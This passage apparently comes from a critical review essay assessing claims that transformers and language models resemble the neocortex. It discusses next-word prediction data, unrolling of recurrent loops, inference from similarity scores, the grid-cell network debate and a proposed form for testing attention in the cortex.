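The best evidence for a shared output comes from behaviour. Goldstein and colleagues asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words in the podcast's transcript in turn. On average, 28% of the guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with the probability that GPT-2 gave it.

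GPT-2 and the participants were both right on 27.6% of words and both wrong on 54.7%. Only the participants were right on 9.2%, and only GPT-2 on 8.4%. Their results therefore matched on 82.3% of words, against about 54% expected by chance (κ of about 0.62).

Some of this agreement comes from the text, since some words are easy for any system to guess. When GPT-2 could see only the last two tokens, the correlation was still 0.46. The participants were reading and had been told to guess, so the result shows that people can make similar predictions, but not that they do so continuously while listening.

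GPT writes by choosing a next word from its predictions and adding it to the text. Ohmae and Ohmae propose that the brain also reuses its prediction circuits for speaking. They cite Nishimoto and colleagues, who fitted a mapping from GPT's activity to brain activity during listening and found that it also worked during speaking, and vice versa. Shared representations of word meaning could produce this result even if the brain did not reuse its predictions. A more direct test would be to interfere with the prediction circuits, which Ohmae and Ohmae say should also impair understanding and speaking.

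### What "both learn by prediction error" means

Ohmae and Ohmae claim that the neocortex, the cerebellum and language models all learn from prediction errors. This claim is about their objective, not their learning rule, because a network could reduce its prediction errors through backpropagation, random feedback weights or, much more slowly, trial and error.

The term "prediction error" also has two meanings here. For GPT-2, it is the surprise that researchers calculate from the model's word probabilities. The model's weights stay fixed while it processes a podcast, and it does not use this value for one word to process the next. In predictive coding, it is a signal that error neurons carry during perception. A stronger brain response to a surprising word could be part of perceiving the word, a signal that changes synapses, or a sign of the effort needed to make sense of the sentence. Only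 the second of these three would be evidence about learning.

The recordings of the language areas don't show what learning rule the cortex uses, because none of them followed a person learning a language or measured a change in a synapse. Ohmae and Ohmae place the shared prediction-error learning at Marr's level of algorithms, but an objective belongs at his top level, the computational level, so the recordings bear on a match at that level. Even without a shared objective, the useful features that Antonello and Huth describe could explain this evidence.

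Experiments on learners would be more informative about the brain's learning objective. Researchers could teach adults an artificial language in which some grammatical rules help to predict the next word and others matter only for meaning. The two kinds of rule would have to occur equally often and be equally easy to perceive and remember. If the brain learned mainly by predicting the next word, people should then pick up the predictive rules sooner.

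### How much text, and which modules?

Ohmae and Ohmae cite an estimate that humans need roughly one ten-thousandth as many words as AI systems to learn language. By that ratio, a model trained on a trillion words would correspond to a person who had encountered 100 million. That is about 11,000 hours of speech at 150 words a minute, or just under two hours a day for 16 years.

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do, but this gap does not show that the objectives differ. Children also see what people are talking about, act on the world and get responses from others, none of which a word count includes. Evolution may also have shaped the circuits they start with. Ohmae and Ohmae suggest that the brain's efficiency may come from its varied cell types and specialised small circuits, whereas a transformer repeats nearly the same structure throughout. That would be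 a difference in architecture, but a better learning rule could also explain the gap.

The brain and language models may also differ in how they adapt to new tasks. A person can follow instructions for an unfamiliar task straight away. Large language models can do something similar through in-context learning, in which instructions in the prompt change what the network does without changing its weights. In people, this ability depends on the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front and side of the brain. One proposal is that this region selects among specialised areas that have each learned particular tasks.

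The original GPT design has no explicit modules of this kind, though researchers have found subcircuits that attention seems to recruit for particular tasks. Some newer models, such as DeepSeek's, use a mixture of experts, which sends each input to a few of many modules. Ohmae and Ohmae see a parallel with the prefrontal cortex but acknowledge that the evidence for it is limited. Both systems select modules, but the modules may divide the work differently, and an expert in a network need not correspond to any task a person would recognise. Researchers could test this by disabling one expert at a time. If experts are specialised in the way proposed for brain areas, the model should lose the ability to do whole tasks rather than get slightly worse at many.

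## Why a list of resemblances is weak evidence

Comparisons of language models with the brain often lead to a broader claim, that the neocortex and the transformer compute in much the same way. Ohmae and Ohmae make this claim in their 2025 review. They had divided circuits into three parts to avoid lists of scattered similarities, but their comparison of the neocortex with the transformer is still a list of that kind. They name four similarities:

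- Both combine information over time.
- Both have a fairly uniform structure and can do many different jobs.
- Both build world models, internal simulations of the outside world, by learning from prediction errors.
- Both use attention.

Ohmae and Ohmae also name two differences between the transformer and the neocortex. The transformer is feedforward and receives its input all at once, while the neocortex has loops and receives its input in sequence. The transformer also has no component that corresponds to an artificial neuron. They think these differences may not be fundamental, because a feedforward network can reproduce any recurrent one, and a small network of ordinary units can perform the same computation as attention.

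Each of these statements is defensible on its own, but together the four similarities and two doubtful differences are much weaker evidence than they seem.

### How much detail counts?

Whether two systems match depends on how detailed the description is. All six items on the list can be described broadly or in detail.

| Item | Broad description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Combining information over time | Both use earlier input to interpret new input | GPT-2 has exact access to up to 1,024 tokens, while a listener keeps a partial, changing trace |
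| Uniform structure | Both repeat one basic design | A transformer repeats nearly identical layers, while the cortex combines many types of cell |
| World models | Both learn to reduce prediction errors | The transformer learns by backpropagation, and the cortex's learning rule is unknown |
| Attention | Both give more weight to relevant input | The transformer compares queries with keys, and nobody has identified either in the cortex |
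| Loops | Both turn a sequence of inputs into outputs | The cortex has loops and the standard transformer does not |
| Units | Both compute weighted sums | The cortex computes with cells, and an attention head has no counterpart to a cell |

All six items are similarities when described broadly, but none is an established similarity when described in detail. Ohmae and Ohmae describe their four similarities broadly. They first describe the two differences in detail, then argue that these disappear in a broader description. A critic could describe all six items in detail and report six differences.

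Either level is valid. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing one before comparing the systems and using it for every item.

### Unrolling a loop

The argument that loops may not matter rests on the equivalence between a loop and a stack of identical layers, which is called unrolling. Take a neuron that keeps half of its previous activity and adds the new input u:

h(t) = 0.5 · h(t−1) + u(t).

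If a recurrent unit keeps half of its activity from one step to the next and receives an input of 1 at each of three steps, its activity is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. A feedforward chain of three units, one for each step, produces the same values if each unit receives that step's input and passes half of its activity to the next unit.

Unrolling works for any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps, including the cerebellum and a step-by-step simulation of the circuit that drives the lobster's stomach. If unrolling made the difference between the cortex and a transformer unimportant, it would do the same for the lobster's circuit and a transformer. It therefore can't show that the cortex and the transformer are especially alike.

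The looped neuron and the chain have the same input-output mapping but different architectures, so they also respond differently to changes. Silencing the neuron stops all activity, but silencing the chain's second unit gives 1, 0, 1. Raising the neuron's loop weight from 0.5 to 0.6 changes every later step, whereas each connection in the chain can be changed separately.

Unrolling also produces a network that looks little like a transformer. For ten minutes of speech at 150 words a minute, a recurrent network that updates once per word would unroll into 1,500 layers with identical weights. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, each with its own weights, however long the text is. Han and colleagues point out a similar mismatch between image networks, because a recurrent network corresponds to a ResNet whose layers share their weights, and the layers of the standard ResNet18 do not.

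Ohmae and Ohmae make a better argument when they point out that researchers have built recurrent networks with attention equivalent to a transformer's, which shows that a circuit can have both loops and attention. But these networks resemble the cortex more than the standard transformer does, so the claim should be about them.

The argument about missing neurons has a similar weakness. According to the review's supplement, Google's 2016 translation system used a trained two-layer network to decide which words to focus on. The transformer replaced this network with a simpler comparison of queries and keys. Ohmae and Ohmae call the assumptions behind this simplification "rather aggressive" and were surprised that accuracy remained comparable. Comparable accuracy does not make the two calculations the same. A large enough network of ordinary units can also imitate nearly any component of any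 system.

### Overlapping items and a missing baseline

Some items on the list overlap. In a transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions in the text, so "combines information over time" and "uses attention" describe the same component. Ohmae and Ohmae also argue that world models allow uniform circuits to do many jobs. If so, versatility is a consequence of having world models, and only two of the four items are independent.

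The list also lacks a baseline, a comparison with another system that shows how many similarities to expect anyway. The review describes a suitable one, the cerebellum. According to Ohmae and Ohmae, it combines past inputs, has a uniform structure with many functions and learns world models from prediction errors, but has no attention. It therefore shares three of the four features with the transformer.

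Older recurrent networks resemble the neocortex about as well as the transformer does. PredNet, a network that learned to predict the next frame of a video, developed internal signals for a rotating face's identity, viewing angle and speed. Its recurrent units are of the same general type as those in Google's 2016 translation system, so that design is versatile too. Only attention distinguishes the transformer from the cerebellum and from these networks, so the case that the transformer especially resembles the neocortex depends almost entirely on attention.

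The graph statistics that attention heads share with brain networks have the same problem, since many social and transport networks share them too.

### Convergence or copying?

Ohmae and Ohmae call the resemblance between AI and the brain convergent evolution. In biology, the term means that separate lineages arrived at similar solutions independently. Humans and octopuses both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. This suggests that a lens and a retina are well suited to seeing. But the two eyes still differ, since the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells in humans and behind them in octopuses.

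A resemblance between brains and AI is informative when the two developed it independently. If a designer copies a dolphin's shape for a submarine, we learn little about swimming from the resemblance. In their 2024 review, Ohmae and Ohmae claimed that AI resembles the brain in more than the features that engineers deliberately copied. Excluding copied features is the right standard, but attention does not meet it, because they also say that engineers designed the transformer with reference to attention in the neocortex.

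Chen and colleagues instead trace the idea of attention to theories of selective attention in cognitive science, but say that nobody designed the transformer to replicate a particular brain mechanism. If they are right, finding the transformer's calculation in the cortex would be surprising, but the shared word "attention" is no evidence that the cortex performs it. On either history, attention adds little to the case for convergence.

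Learning to predict the next word is a better candidate for independent convergence. Language AI moved from supervised translation to filling in masked words and then to next-word prediction, and Ohmae and Ohmae say that neuroscientific theories of language did not inspire this shift. The brain and language AI may both have settled on prediction because it can be learned without anyone supplying the right answers.

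Ohmae and Ohmae write that GPT's success prompted neuroscientists to look for next-word prediction in the brain. This is a sensible way to find hypotheses, but it makes a list of resemblances grow faster than a list of differences, because researchers have more reason to test the brain for features found in AI systems than for features AI systems lack.

### Affirming the consequent

Even a list without overlaps would not establish that two systems work the same way. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that much of the field makes a mistake in reasoning. Researchers assume that if a model works as the brain does, its activity should correlate with brain recordings. When they find such a correlation, they conclude that the model works as the brain does. This is affirming the consequent, which is invalid because something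 else could have produced the correlation.

Two clocks can have identical faces and tell the time equally well even though one runs on gears and the other on a microchip. A person who opens the digital clock learns nothing about the gears in the other. Philosophers call it multiple realizability when different mechanisms can perform the same function.

Guest and Martin also notice that researchers treat successes and failures differently. If correlating with human data proved that a model did what people do, a model that behaved unlike people could not correlate with that data. But when a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, researchers usually adjust the network or its training and keep trusting the correlation. Ohmae and Ohmae do something similar with their list, counting the similarities and looking for reasons to discount the differences.

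The criticism proves less than it first seems to. Much good science reasons from an observation to its best explanation, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that this has the same logical form. A wet street doesn't prove that it rained, but it is some evidence of rain. Its strength depends on how often streets are wet for other reasons. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × P(resemblance if the mechanism is shared) / P(resemblance if it is not).

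The strength of a resemblance as evidence for a shared mechanism depends on the ratio between how likely it is if the mechanisms are the same and how likely it is if they differ. Two working clocks show the same time whatever is inside them, so the ratio is 1 and the resemblance is no evidence about the mechanism. If both clocks stop unless somebody winds them every week, the ratio is large, because a digital clock would keep going.

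The ratio also determines how much weight to give each item on a list. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that the cortex works like a transformer and not like a recurrent network without attention. If the reader treats the four similarities as independent, and each as three times as likely if the cortex works like a transformer, the odds are multiplied by 3 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 81 and the probability rises to 95%. But three of the similarities are about equally likely on both views, so their ratio is about 1. Only attention changes the odds, which raises the probability to 43%. With these invented numbers, the same list leads to 95% or 43% depending on the ratio assigned to each item. A difference, such as the transformer's lack of loops, would have a ratio below 1 and lower the odds.

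In their review, Ohmae and Ohmae also make the inference that Guest and Martin warn against. They cite studies in which a transformer's attention signals best accounted for activity in higher language areas, and they take this as direct support for the view that the cortex performs attention at every stage. But the signals would probably fit the activity well even if the cortex used context in some other way, because they contain information about each word's context, which any system that understands sentences needs.

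### Grid cells in trained networks

Research on navigation shows how such an inference can go wrong. A grid cell fires at places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Animals can track their position by adding up their own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. This is called path integration. From 2018, several teams trained recurrent networks on path integration, found units that resembled grid cells, and concluded that path integration gives rise to grid cells.

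In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how much this result depended on the networks' design. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, the units' activation function, the training method and the form in which the network had to report its position. Most networks learned the task, with errors below 10 centimetres. Few developed grid-like units, even though a single such unit counted as success and the search concentrated on settings that had worked before.

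Whether networks developed grid cells depended most on the form of the target output. Networks that reported coordinates did not develop them, and neither did networks whose output units each had to be active around one place. Grid-like units appeared when each output unit also had to be suppressed in a ring around its place, and then only for certain shapes of this target.

Older, hand-built models explain why the ring matters. In these models, each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits more distant ones. Let the excitation have strength α_E and width σ_E, and the inhibition strength α_I and width σ_I. The pattern that grows fastest has a spatial frequency k given by

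k² = 2 / (σ_E² − σ_I²) · ln(α_E σ_E³ / (α_I σ_I³)).

If excitation and inhibition have equal strengths and widths of 1 and 2, the fastest-growing pattern has a wavenumber k of about 1.18 and repeats every 2π/k ≈ 5.3 units of distance. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. Without inhibition, the fastest-growing pattern is uniform activity, so no grid forms. Training a network on targets with a ring can give its units similar interactions, but the exact conditions for a grid are stricter.

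The spacing of the grids in the trained networks also depended on the target width the programmer chose. Almost every network had only one spacing, whereas the brain has several, each about 1.4 times the next smaller one. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more like real place cells, with varied widths and several active places per cell, the networks still tracked position well but the grids disappeared.

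Ben Sorscher, Gabriel Mel and others, who had helped develop the original theory, defended it in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) and set out their full account in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). They maintain that networks trained on path integration do develop hexagonal grids if their units can't have negative firing rates, and that the mathematics of pattern formation explains when and why. They also report that their trained networks fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models do.

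On this view, many failures don't refute the theory if it correctly predicts which settings will fail. This is a fair reply, and part of the large search supports it, since networks with settings outside the range allowed by an earlier version of the theory did not form grids. But most networks inside the range didn't either. In one search of 1,086 runs within it, only one run did as well as the established recipe, and two other runs with the same settings but a different random start did poorly. The critics also challenge the theory in later work, including *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023). In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), they maintain that grid-like units almost never appear unless researchers build them in by other means.

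The theory is still disputed, but both sides name conditions beyond path integration. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) also found grid-like units in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They interpret this as a sign that grid codes are useful for both brains and machines. The result also makes grid-like units in a network poor evidence about which task produced grid cells in the brain.

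Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that different objectives can have the same solution, and that one objective can have many solutions. For example, (w − 3)² and |w − 3| are both smallest at w = 3, so knowing the solution isn't enough to identify the objective. Two networks can also compute y = 6x with different weights.

A high similarity score does not remove the doubt. Aran Nayebi and others had reported that networks trained on path integration predicted recordings from the grid-cell region of mice almost as well as other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the scores partly reflect how many independent directions the networks' activity varies in, which they measure by the participation ratio:

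(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance in direction i. Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give only about 1.5. More directions give a linear fit more to work with. Networks with higher ratios did have higher scores, although Schaeffer and colleagues caution that this is not yet strong evidence.

### Why a shared solution can still be informative

Defenders of these comparisons reply that a useful model keeps the details that matter for a function and leaves out the rest. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, point out that one person's brain does not explain another's, although the two match in almost every detail. A broad description of attention or prediction is therefore not a fault in itself, and adding detail does not always improve it.

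The defence is stronger when the task is hard. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have argued that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. If so, two systems that solve the same hard task probably share more than their answers. For example, a system with three yes-or-no inputs can receive eight combinations of them, so it could compute any of 256 yes-or-no functions. A task that fixes the right answer for four combinations leaves 16 possible functions, and one that fixes seven leaves two.

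Even when the task in this example fixes all eight answers, many circuits can compute the resulting function. A hard task narrows the possible input-output mappings, but it narrows the possible mechanisms only if few of them can do the job with the available cells, energy and training. Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticise the grid-cell models, still expect any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs to represent round red objects in some form. They don't expect individual units to match unless the task leaves almost no freedom.

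Training many different networks on a task can test whether it is hard enough to force them towards one solution. Path integration was not, since thousands of networks solved it without grid cells. Predicting text written by millions of people is far harder, so shared solutions between networks and brains are more plausible there. But in vision, beyond a certain accuracy, networks that were better at recognising objects were little or no better at predicting responses in the visual cortex. If hard tasks were forcing networks and brains towards one solution, the match should have kept improving.

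Doerig and colleagues also argue that one failure is not enough to reject a whole approach, because every prediction depends on additional assumptions that could be wrong. When astronomers saw planets stray from the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, they kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, Doerig and colleagues judge a research programme by whether it keeps producing new predictions, some of which turn out to be right. In a failing programme, researchers repeatedly confirm very similar ideas.

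This answers Guest and Martin's complaint about unequal treatment, because researchers may reasonably keep a model that has failed a test. But explaining away a difference is acceptable only if the explanation leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong, as positing the unseen planet did. Unrolling the cortex's loops yields no such prediction. Adding a fifth resemblance of the same kind would be closer to collecting repeated confirmations.

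Ohmae and Ohmae's idea about attention does better by this standard. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the brain selects relevant signals at an early or a late stage. If the cortex selects at every stage, as a transformer does, that would explain why nobody has found a single site of selection. Other theories could explain this too, but the proposal is specific enough to test.

### A form for partial similarities

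A claim of partial similarity is easier to check if it is written as a form with seven entries. The table applies this form to the claim that the neocortex, like a transformer, uses attention at every stage of language processing. Nobody has run this exact test.

| Entry | What it states | Attention in the neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Which part of the circuit matches | The input-output mapping of each stage in the language areas, not the wiring or the learning rule |
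| Level of description | Which details must match and which may differ | The influence of an earlier word must depend on the words themselves and not only on how long ago it came; the softmax and the cell types may differ |
| Measure | The score, the recordings and the stimuli | How much a transformer's attention signals improve predictions of brain activity during stories left out of the fitting |
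| Ceiling | The best score that the noise allows | An estimate for each area from repeated hearings of the same story |
| Baseline | The score without the claimed feature | Speech sounds, sentence position and fixed word vectors, plus an untrained transformer |
| Rival model | A specific alternative that could explain the same result | A recurrent network without attention that predicts the next word equally well |
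| Prediction that could fail | A result that would count against the claim | Changing the last word of a sentence changes which earlier word the brain activity reflects |

Ohmae and Ohmae name the brain area and claim that attention signals explain its activity best, but their claim leaves out the noise ceiling and the baseline. Before anyone uses the measure on brains, it also needs a recovery test to check whether it can identify which model, the transformer or the recurrent network, generated a set of simulated data.

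The last entry in the table requires an experiment that separates relevance from distance. Experimenters could compare "The sofa did not fit through the door because it was too wide" with the same sentence ending in "narrow". "Wide" describes the sofa and "narrow" describes the door, but each noun is the same distance from the end in both versions. If an earlier word's influence depends only on its distance, activity after the last word should reflect the sofa and the door in the same proportions in both versions. If the cortex weights words by relevance, activity should reflect the sofa more after "wide" and the door more after "narrow". The experimenters would use many such sentences, with each noun appearing equally often in both roles, so that the last word alone could not reveal the answer.

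The claim that the brain weights words by relevance at every stage needs further evidence. The effect should appear in early language areas as well as late ones, and in the early areas it should appear before signals could return from the late ones. Electrodes inside the skull record fast enough to check this timing. If only the late areas show the effect, the brain may still weight words by relevance, but not at every stage.

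Even if the effect appeared at every stage, that alone would not favour the transformer. A recurrent network can also learn to use the last word to determine which earlier word matters, as long as it retains information about both. The rival model tests this possibility. If the recurrent network predicts the recordings as well as the transformer does, the experiment supports attention in the broad sense of the list but not a special resemblance to the transformer.
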